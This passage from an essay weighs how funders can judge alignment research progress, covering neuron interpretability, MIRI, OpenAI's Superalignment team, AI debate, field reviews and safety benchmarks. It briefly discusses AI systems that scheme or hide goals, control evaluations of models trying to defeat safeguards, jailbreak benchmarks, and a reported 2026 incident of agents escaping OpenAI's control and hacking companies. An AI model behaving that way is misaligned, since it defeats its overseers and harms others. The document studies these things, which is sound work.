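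In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons were as sparse a set of units as SAE features. That October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the original evidence for superposition had been misread. Some of that evidence came from Cammarata's own work with Chris Olah, now at Anthropic. In 2019 they had found that an image model seemed to spread its concept of a car over neurons for dogs, and they took this to mean that the network was storing the concept there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata went back to the model and found that no later neuron read that combination.

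Cammarata also retrained the same kind of image model, at the same size and on the same data, but with modern design improvements. The share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99 to 100%. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity, and the two sides can do different things. Cammarata warned that the estimate depends on how strongly a neuron has to fire before it counts and on what counts as one job. The 90% figure also can't be compared directly with the 1.7% from 2023, which came from a different model and measure.

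A researcher who publicly reverses a well-known finding of their own has clearly updated. How strong the new evidence is depends on whether the tests could have produced the opposite result. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) listed three results that would have counted against neurons. Single neurons might have had no identifiable role, each might have responded strongly to too wide a range of inputs for a short description to cover, or the descriptions might have been too vague to predict when a neuron fires. They tested each possibility on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

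Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make it fire. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text, and a neuron that responds to Colorado will rarely fire on a random passage. A harder test replaced a neuron with a simulation based only on its description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

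Outside researchers soon questioned how far this would generalise. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the work but pointed out that nobody outside the major laboratories can tell whether it applies to those laboratories' private models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep when allowed the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many for each token as the smallest. Anyone studying a larger model neuron by neuron therefore has more neurons to examine.

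Shone and Dunlap (2026), both researchers at Anthropic and one of them in its fellowship programme, ran a separate test of the case against neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model responds to mentions of John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also to passages about the Gospel writer John. These seem unrelated if one considers only what makes the neuron fire, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

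*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on safety work, which is closer to the kind of test that SAEs had failed. It found that neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods, and could help an auditor find hidden behaviour. Neurons were usually better at detecting harmful text than searches for keywords or similar passages, but they did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In March 2025, DeepMind had counted a loss to that kind of classifier against SAEs. One advantage of neurons is that they come with the model, whereas researchers have to train an SAE before they can find out whether it helps.

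## Other alignment agendas that changed, stopped or continued

Few alignment agendas leave as full a record as sparse autoencoders, so for most the main evidence is what the people in charge said when they changed course. Their reasons vary widely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, gave up its main research programme because its leaders had lost hope in it. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team after its leaders quit, one of them over the company's priorities. Research on AI debate has continued since 2018, but experiments have narrowed what its supporters can claim.

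### MIRI's main research programme

Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. The resulting network may work well, but nobody designed its reasoning or fully understands it. In 2017 MIRI began looking for a different way to build AI, so that people would understand the system well enough to align it. MIRI described part of the aim as "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", and kept most of the work private.

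In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. It changed course a year later. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) gave "less concrete progress than we expected" as the reason for the change.

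This was probably an update, since MIRI would presumably have carried on if it had got the concrete results. But outsiders have to take MIRI's word for it, because MIRI hadn't published what it expected to achieve by when, or most of what it found. Soares also thought the work was moving too slowly given how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive, so MIRI might have continued with the same results if it had expected AGI later.

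Soares didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory, which is Duhem's problem again. MIRI didn't solve it, and many of its staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. The failure also didn't make MIRI's leaders more hopeful about other people's alignment proposals, most of which they had already been pessimistic about.

Some of the researchers left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved on to new experiments. MIRI's donors kept supporting it. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, gave $4.38 million in 2020, and MIRI had enough support to skip its usual winter fundraiser. According to MIRI (2025), its yearly spending fell to a low of $5.4 million in 2022 but was back up to about $7.1 million by 2025. A funder who looked only at the budget could have missed that the main research programme had ended.

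### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a more promising plan. In 2023 it made policy its main objective, particularly an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Public communication was meant to support this, and research became a lower priority. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI made the change because it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and more hopeful that governments would agree to stop.

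The first reason was partly that MIRI thought research across the whole field, including its own, had made little progress relative to what was needed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which made the deadline seem closer.

The second reason was public opinion. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide moratorium was the magazine's most-read page for a week. At a US Senate forum on AI, the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. Malo Bourgon, who had become MIRI's chief executive, wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this much interest at the start of the year. That admission is a good sign, because an organisation merely reaffirming its plans would have had no reason to be surprised. But the surprise was about politics, and would have been a reason for more policy work even if MIRI's research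 had been going well.

Bourgon said the new plan seemed more likely to work than any other plan MIRI knew of, but didn't claim that it was likely to. One staff member disagreed with the change in a note to the announcement, arguing that research was still MIRI's comparative advantage and that MIRI should do more empirical work that regulators could use. A commenter expected MIRI to fail at politics while putting people off technical research.

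MIRI had changed direction several times before. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. In 2013, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it cut back on public outreach to concentrate on mathematical research, which is roughly the reverse of what it did ten years later. These changes show that MIRI is willing to drop a strategy, but they don't show that evidence prompted each one. In 2024 a reader of MIRI's June newsletter was still asking for a post-mortem of the 2013 decision.

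By the end of 2025 MIRI consisted mainly of a communications team and a governance team, and supported only a small amount of technical alignment research. It tried to raise $6 million, and said it didn't know how many of its past funders would support the new work. It received $1.8 million from donors and $1.6 million in matching funds, a little over half its target. This was its first fundraiser in six years, so there is no recent one to compare it with, but at least some of its earlier funding seems to have depended on the old agenda or the old circumstances.

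MIRI was still campaigning in late 2026. Soares and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had been a bestseller, and Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) noted on its first anniversary that a member of Congress had held it up in the chamber. Book sales are one proxy for the success of policy work. MIRI said in 2025 that media coverage wasn't the end goal and that it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence. It planned to hire someone to measure which arguments were working.

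Other people in the field made a similar change, putting more effort into a global pause after ChatGPT. Alexander (2026) argued in *Against SURA* that they had been right to do this but had since gone too far. He wrote that many newcomers didn't know anyone had ever planned for what to do if the pause fails and AI companies have to do the best alignment research they can in a short time. If he is right, the field responded to real evidence but changed its priorities too much.

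### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that it would try to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people). Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike would lead a new team, which OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, check that it could be trusted, and then run it at a large scale to do the remaining research.

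The team's best-known result came that December, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). People will eventually have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are, and the team studied a version of this problem that could already be tested. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2, and checked whether it would merely copy the weaker model's mistakes. With a modified training method, GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on a set of language tasks, but it did much less well at learning which chatbot answers people prefer. The results were mixed but encouraging, and they gave OpenAI no obvious reason to stop.

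Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, saying it would spread the remaining members across its other research groups. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to the promised 20%.

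Neither OpenAI nor Leike attributed the team's closure to a research result. The closure is therefore almost no evidence of whether the plan could have worked, although someone who later saw only a closed team and an abandoned four-year goal might assume that the research had failed. The team's computing power was also in dispute. If OpenAI had published how much the team used, outsiders could judge whether the plan ever had a fair trial.

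Some of the work continued elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to work on similar problems, and Sutskever co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. In its annual review of the field at the end of 2025, the consultancy Arb Research listed Safe Superintelligence as active but with no technical safety work published that year. Arb still counted using weaker models to supervise stronger ones as an active agenda. It found several safety teams at OpenAI, but "no named successor to Superalignment" and no public alignment agenda.

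The four years would have run until July 2027. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents got out of OpenAI's control and hacked other companies in the summer of 2026, so the team's problem was still unsolved.

### Debate, an agenda that continued

Superalignment's plan relied on *scalable oversight*, using AI to help people judge AI work that they couldn't check alone. One of the oldest proposals of this kind is debate, described in *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. The judge doesn't need to follow the whole argument, because each side attacks the weakest step in the other's case until the dispute comes down to one small point that the judge can check.

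Irving and colleagues' central claim was that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They supported it with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. If both sides play perfectly, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. With a single adviser, the same judge could settle only questions in NP, a class that most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

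"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which a judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, the judge was right 59% of the time. When two AI debaters chose the pixels, this rose to 89%. But the judge was a simple program, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would be good judges.

Tests with people exposed a more serious problem. Barnes (2020), in *Debate update*, described how a dishonest debater can break a false claim into a long chain of plausible steps. One step must be wrong, but neither side can find it. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater would say the same about a long, correct argument. Researchers who were trying to make debate work found this "obfuscated arguments" problem, which counted directly against the central claim.

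Later experiments gave results that at first seem to conflict:

| Experiment | Who argued | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) | People, in short written exchanges | Judges did no better with the arguments than without them |
| Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) | People, in longer debates | Judges were right 84% of the time, against 74% with a single adviser |
| Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) | Language models | Human judges were right 88% of the time, against 60% with no help |
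| Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) | Language models, with weaker models as judges | Debate beat a single adviser on every task, but didn't always beat a judge working alone |

Much of the difference comes from the baseline. The single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so a second adviser who pointed out the errors was bound to help. A judge answering alone is a harder baseline to beat, at least when the judge has all the relevant information. Kenton and colleagues found that debate clearly beat this baseline when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but results on other tasks were mixed.

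The good results in the table therefore mainly show that debate can give a judge information the judge lacks. They are weaker evidence that debate can help a judge who has all the information but isn't clever enough to use it, which is the situation people would be in with superhuman AI.

The theory of debate changed too. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that one side should break a claim into parts while the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. They proved that under these rules an honest debater can win without far more computing power than its opponent, assuming the answer doesn't depend on tiny errors in those estimates.

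Experiments changed the debate method and led its supporters to replace a broad claim about lying with narrower claims that hold under stated conditions. The hard core hasn't changed. Arb's 2025 entry on debate still gives the idea as "in the limit, it's easier to compellingly argue for true claims". The agenda also hasn't depended on one employer. It began at OpenAI, and by 2025 much of the work was taking place at Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

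By Lakatos's standard, the new rules are progress if they lead to a prediction that the old ones didn't. For example, trained debaters should be able to win with obfuscated arguments under the old rules but not under the new ones. A funder could ask for an experiment to test this, and ask the researchers beforehand what they would do if the prediction failed.

### The Shallow reviews as a record of the field

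Case studies favour famous agendas. The best source for a wider view is a series of three yearly lists. The first, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), included anything its compilers had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. They complained that the field had "nearly no ratchet", because there was no common knowledge of which ideas people had abandoned or why. One of them wrote that the live agendas had changed completely in five years.

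The review's method became more systematic in 2025. The compilers spent about an hour on each entry for the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, and about two hours for the 2025 edition. For the 2025 edition, according to the project's *Methodology* page, they also collected more than 3,000 links, filtered them with a language model, and went through the rest by hand. They asked 50 researchers to check the entries in their own areas. They moved agendas with no public output that year to the bottom of the list, and those they knew to be inactive to a "Graveyard". For most of these, they first asked the people involved whether they had missed anything.

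It is tempting to treat the lists as a panel, a survey that follows the same subjects from year to year, and to calculate how many agendas die. But a missing or new name can mean several things:

- **A new label.** The 2023 list had "prosaic alignment", which it described as nudging models by optimising their output. The 2025 list has the same description under "iterative alignment".
- **A merger.** In 2023 "activation engineering", which changes a model's internal activations to steer it, appeared under both interpretability and control. A reader suggested combining it with other work on editing models. That would have removed an entry without ending any research.
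- **An oversight.** "Social-instinct AGI", which studies the brain circuits behind human social instincts, was on the 2023 list but missing from the 2024 one. The researcher behind it pointed this out in a comment, and the compilers put it back.
- **A real change.** *Pragmatic interpretability* has its own entry in 2025, the year Google DeepMind adopted that approach.
- **Growth.** In 2023 "control evaluations", which test whether safeguards would hold even if a model were trying to defeat them, appeared as a project of one organisation, Redwood Research. By 2025 the control entry also named the UK institute and three leading AI companies.

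The 2025 Graveyard is short. It includes "Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation", half of Meta's research lab FAIR, and "Science of Evals", though the last has a pointer to related work. The entries give no reasons, so they don't show whether any of these agendas ended because of a result, but they are useful to a funder as a list of people to ask.

The categories have also changed. In 2024 the main division was between understanding models and controlling them, while in 2025 it was between methods that look inside a model and methods that don't. The compilers also tried to define agendas more by the type of solution and less by the charisma of their leaders. An agenda named after its leader could therefore disappear under the new scheme even if that person continued the same work.

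The number of links in the reviews rose from about 200 to 300 to 800 over the three years. Arb explained, "We looked harder and the field has grown", and estimated that the field was growing by around 20% a year. That growth alone would have raised 300 links to only about 360. If that estimate is roughly right, most of the increase came from searching harder.

Someone advised the compilers of the 2024 review not to publish it, because its length would mislead people into thinking there had been a lot of progress. They published it with the warning that ["activity is not the same as progress"]. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for the 2025 edition and also funds several of the agendas in it.

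### Failures that nobody publishes

The 2024 and 2025 reviews use only public information, so they leave out failures that nobody wrote up. The 2023 review also drew on private correspondence, but it was meant to list agendas that were still active. In an online discussion of how the field had changed since September 2023, one anonymous researcher mentioned several new papers on scalable oversight. The researcher had also heard rumours of unsuccessful experiments "that never saw the light of day", which made it harder to know what to conclude from the published ones.

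This is second-hand and unconfirmed, so it can't count as evidence that scalable oversight doesn't work. But even a few unpublished failures could matter. Suppose each successful experiment doubles the odds that a method works and each failure halves them. Three published successes would raise a funder's confidence from 50% to 89%. Learning of three unpublished failures would bring it back to 50%.

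Researchers sometimes have good reasons to keep their findings secret. MIRI and others worried that theirs might help companies build more powerful AI. But Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has advised Open Philanthropy on AI risk, argued that secret results are probably not very good, because they get little outside criticism and because people with impressive results are tempted to share them. The argument appears in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews that the research organisation FAR.AI published in 2024. MIRI's verdict on its own private programme fits Cotra's view, though one case is weak evidence.

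The record also has a survivorship bias. MIRI had reserves, staff and loyal donors, so it survived to explain what had gone wrong. A two-person project that runs out of money may leave only a name in the Graveyard. The explanations that do exist come from people with something at stake. Leike was leaving after a dispute with his employer, and MIRI needed its donors to support whatever it did next. Neither account is necessarily wrong, but a funder should look for a second source, like the one Fortune provided for the computing-power dispute.

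The FAR.AI interviews give an outside, though dated, view of some of these agendas. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts, among other things, what mistakes the field had made. There was no consensus, but the most common complaint, made by nine of them, was that the field had relied too much on abstract arguments. Four applied this to research, and two of those pointed to MIRI's use of idealised models of agents. Adrià Garriga-Alonso expected the theory-only projects of the day to turn out like earlier ones, which in his view "did not work that well".

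The interviewer warned that the sample wasn't representative and that nobody from MIRI was available to take part. The numbers are minimums, since not every subject came up in every interview. The answers have a mixed record as forecasts so far. Interpretability aimed at reverse-engineering models was among the directions that excited people most. About a year later, Google DeepMind deprioritized its work on SAEs, then the most prominent method in that area. Cotra had been more doubtful about this kind of interpretability, saying that researchers had "no traction" on it and might not have time for a breakthrough.

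Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI before moving to Anthropic, defended MIRI's earlier theoretical research in an interview. He said that when MIRI did much of that work, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best option available. By the time of the interview, he thought the best work was all empirical. A funder reviewing an old grant could easily confuse whether the work was a reasonable bet when it began with whether it still was after better models arrived. Hubinger separates these questions, though his defence doesn't show that the theory succeeded.

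## What alignment papers and benchmarks can show about progress

A funder can't count on researchers to announce their failures, but can read their papers and ask whether a failure would have been visible. For example, would readers find out if the experiment had worked only once in five attempts? Did anyone outside the team try to break the result?

### Five markers and ten papers

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University tried to count how often alignment papers provide this kind of information. Navaie starts from the premise that while most AI researchers want to show what a system can do, alignment researchers have to show what it won't do, even when someone is trying to make it misbehave. They therefore learn more from the 0.1% of cases that went wrong than from the 99.9% that didn't.

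Navaie scores each paper yes or no on five markers. The registered plan calls for at least 30 randomly sampled papers and two coders. So far there is a pilot of ten papers, which Navaie coded alone:

| Marker | Papers that met it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 40% | 17–69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 10% | 2–40% |
| Independent verification of the central claim | 0% | 0–28% |
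| Discusses remaining risk or uncertainty | 90% | 60–98% |
| Complete reporting | 10% | 2–40% |

None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside attack on its central claim. Navaie concludes that citing such checks can't be common in alignment research.

Ten papers can't show much more than that. When a sample of $n$ papers contains no examples, the upper limit of this kind of interval is $3.84/(n + 3.84)$, which is 27.8% for ten papers and would be 11% for thirty. If one alignment paper in ten cited an outside check, a random sample of ten would still contain none about 35% of the time. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the coder's mistakes, and with only one coder, nobody can tell how many there were.

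Another problem with the marker is that a paper usually comes out before anyone else has had a chance to replicate it, so it can hardly cite a replication. Someone who applied the marker to the first papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would probably have recorded no independent verification, even though other groups later tested the method severely. Later papers are a better place for a funder to look.

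The 40% rate of worst-case reporting mostly reflects which papers were sampled. All four papers with worst-case reporting were about red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws) or robustness, where adversarial testing is the topic. None of the six papers on interpretability or on training models from human feedback included it.

Navaie credits the field for the 90%, but calls the marker a deliberately low bar, since any substantive discussion of limitations passes. Most researchers would include such a discussion whatever their results, so its presence is weak evidence of whether they would notice a failure.

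### The audit of eight papers

Navaie separately audited eight influential papers, including OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI. This time, Navaie scored each paper 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (meets the standard) on each of eight principles, such as full reporting and independent verification.

A second coder scored three of the papers, which gave 24 scores to compare. The two coders agreed on 83% of them, with a kappa of 0.79. Kappa measures agreement beyond what luck would produce:

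$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the coders agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If two coders would agree half the time by chance and actually agree 90% of the time, kappa is 0.8. Navaie used a weighted version, in which a disagreement between scores of 0 and 2 counts four times as much as a disagreement of one point.

A kappa of 0.79 indicates good agreement, but 24 scores from three papers leave a lot of room for error. The kappa also shows only that two people can apply the rubric in the same way. Navaie acknowledges that nobody has tested whether papers with higher scores hold up better.

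The rubric may not be able to distinguish one paper from another, either. Every paper scored 0 on full reporting and on uncertainty accounting, and every research area averaged exactly 1 on two other principles. Navaie writes that independent verification scored "near zero across all groups", but the averages in the paper's table are 0.75, 0, 1 and 1 for the four areas. A team scores 1 on that principle if it checked its own work well without outside help, so teams in some areas did check their work better than teams in others.

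Navaie's proposals for funders may be more useful than the scores. One is to spend 5 to 10% of a safety research budget on grants for people who want to refute prominent claims. Another is to choose by lottery which major safety claims get an independent check. Claims that steer a research agenda would also need an analysis plan, a report of null results and everything another team needs to repeat the work. A funder could adopt any of these proposals without waiting for the full study.

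### Safetywashing

Alignment researchers often measure progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks. A model's score on a safety benchmark can rise simply because the model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave that name to presenting capability improvements as safety progress, and measured how strongly scores on safety benchmarks correlate with general capabilities.

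They first collected the scores of many language models on ordinary capability benchmarks, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and put every benchmark on the same scale. They then found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. Each model's capability score is its position along that component:

$$\text{capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

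where $B$ is the table of scores, with a row for each model. This single number captured about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models.

Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between each safety ranking and the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the order was the same, and a negative one means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. The researchers called any correlation below 40% low.

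| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 89% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | BBQ Ambiguous | −37% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
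| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | WMDP | −88% |

"Safetywashing" (2024) found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it tested correlated closely with models' general capabilities. The models were from early 2024, such as Llama 3, so the exact figures are out of date.

An improvement in a benchmark score can be real even when the score correlates highly with capabilities. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users benefit, but this would probably have happened without any safety research, so it isn't evidence that a safety agenda is working. Ren and colleagues suggest that safety researchers leave such problems to ordinary progress and work on those that will remain.

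I think it goes too far to treat scalable oversight as mostly repackaged capability work on the grounds that its researchers use QuALITY, a reading test. A debate experiment can use QuALITY's questions to compare judges who hear a debate with judges who don't. More capable models tend to score higher on QuALITY, but that doesn't affect the comparison.

### A rising score without safer behaviour

Ren and colleagues give a clear example of how a safety score can mislead. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, which helps people know when to trust it. Researchers sometimes measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence $c$ and is right a fraction $a$ of the time, the score is

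$$(c - a)^2 + a(1 - a)$$

Only the first term is about calibration. The second shrinks as a model that is usually right becomes more accurate. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Calibration term | Accuracy term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| New | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| New but overconfident | 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

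The old and new models are both perfectly calibrated, so the whole improvement from 0.24 to 0.09 comes from capability. The overconfident model is worse calibrated than the old one, since it claims to be certain and is wrong one time in ten. Its company could still report that the score had improved by more than half.

In real chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A measure based on the calibration term alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

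Suppose a company spends a year on honesty research, releases a bigger model and reports a better TruthfulQA score. A bigger model would probably have scored better anyway, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and the score is little evidence that the research worked. Testing the same model with and without the new technique would give better evidence. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will stick to a rule like this, noting that image recognition researchers had metrics that controlled for capability and later drifted away from them. They prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design. But a funder can require the comparison as a condition of the grant.

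They also list grant applications as a cause of safetywashing, since researchers applying to a safety funder have a reason to describe capability work as safety work.

### What later studies of benchmarks found

In September 2026, a much larger study by Desai, Truong and colleagues, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, partly confirmed these results. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was negative, so more capable models did worse.

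Companies often report BBQ as their only bias benchmark. One BBQ question asks which of two people is strong, given only that they go to the gym together, and the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might pick the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues had earlier found a low correlation for BBQ's ambiguous questions and a high one, 77%, for a version with enough information to answer. Whether BBQ counts as a safety benchmark therefore depends on which score a company reports.

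Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks meant to measure the same safety property often ranked models differently, a problem Ren's method can't detect. For refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content, some correlations between benchmarks were around zero or negative. This may be because words like "bias" cover several different things, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad. But a funder who hears that a method "reduces bias" would need to know which benchmark showed this, and whether any others did.

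In one comparison, benchmarks that used another language model to grade answers resembled each other more than benchmarks about the same property did. A team could therefore get different results by changing its grader, even if the behaviour it cares about stayed the same.

A low correlation with capability doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues warned. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused their data to compare the benchmarks that had passed their test. Apart from three jailbreak benchmarks, many had very low correlations with one another, so passing doesn't mean that they measure a shared quality called safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability with the LMArena leaderboard,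 where people vote for the answers they prefer, but Ren and colleagues had counted the same leaderboard, under its earlier name, as an alignment benchmark.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, looked at four benchmarks for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf instead of only answering questions. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what agents did and say which were unsafe. Its main score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct, because that is how many of the records are unsafe. Its score is

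$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.527}{1 + 0.527} \approx 0.69$$

That beats five of the 21 real models, all of which could distinguish some safe records from unsafe ones. Anyone could have found this flaw in a few minutes by scoring the simplest baseline.

These researchers also got a misleading result from a small sample. With seven models, two of the benchmarks appeared to trade off, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. A funder should be suspicious of any claim about "models in general" that is based on only seven.

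Whether a safety score reflected capability also depended on how the score was calculated. On the same R-Judge answers, Wang and colleagues found that general knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with a score that counts both missed risks and false alarms, but 0.16 with one that counts only false alarms. So Ren's warning has held up, but the result for one benchmark can't be carried over to another, or even to another way of scoring the same answers.

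### Research that no experiment can settle yet

Some alignment research has no benchmark. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. They evaluate "number-go-up" research by checking whether a metric improved. They evaluate "normal science" by asking whether an experiment was sound and what else the proposed explanation predicts. Conceptual research has neither useful experiments nor formal proofs, so people can only evaluate it by thinking and arguing about it.

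Carlsmith regards much of alignment as normal science and is fairly optimistic about people's ability to judge it. Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual alignment research, which includes developing strategies that nobody can test yet, describing new threats, and arguing that a whole body of evidence makes a system safe. Carlsmith's reason is that people have a weak record of settling this kind of question. Philosophers and political thinkers still disagree about very old questions, and alignment researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is any good.

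Research can move from one category to another. Carlsmith lists the original debate proposal as conceptual, but by the end of 2020, tests with people had exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments. A funder of conceptual work could ask what would have to exist before someone could test it, and return to the question of testing once that exists.

A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual progress. The reader had recently looked up how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain chemicals and found very different numbers. More data doesn't help much until someone works out whether the sources were measuring the same thing. The objection is right about how scientists think, but Carlsmith's categories are about what evidence is available to check the result. A neuroscientist who has misunderstood a measurement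 can usually find out from another experiment, while someone with a mistaken theory about superhuman AI might not find out until such an AI exists.

Most agendas mix normal science with conceptual questions. In the invented lie-detector agenda, testing whether the probe catches a new kind of lie is normal science, but whether catching lies would be enough to prevent a disaster is a conceptual question, at least for now. Good results on the first question can make the whole agenda look well tested.

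Outside criticism still works on conceptual research, but it is better at exposing flaws than at confirming there are none. Other people can usually check a gap that a reviewer points out, but nobody can check that the reviewer missed nothing. A list of specific objections, with the changes the researchers made in response, is therefore better evidence than a favourable review.

### When many studies share one mistake

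AI companies increasingly plan to have AI agents do alignment research. In May 2026, four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, including Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent the alignment method called debate, argued that this could go badly wrong even if the agents weren't trying to sabotage anything. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which agents help estimate the probability that the next, more capable model is "scheming", or secretly pursuing its own goal.

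Directly measuring whether a model is safe would mean putting it somewhere it could do serious harm and waiting to see what it does, so researchers use proxies such as honesty tests, probes of the model's activations and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how strong the evidence from each proxy is. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement on such questions is often wrong in consistent ways, so training agents to satisfy human reviewers won't correct the errors.

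The researchers also have to combine the results, and they can make mistakes in doing so even if every study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each suggest a model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose each paper had a 0.8 probability of a favourable result if the model is safe and 0.4 if it is scheming. If the ten results were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be $2^{10}$, or 1,024, which would raise a reader's confidence that the model is safe from 50% to 99.9%.

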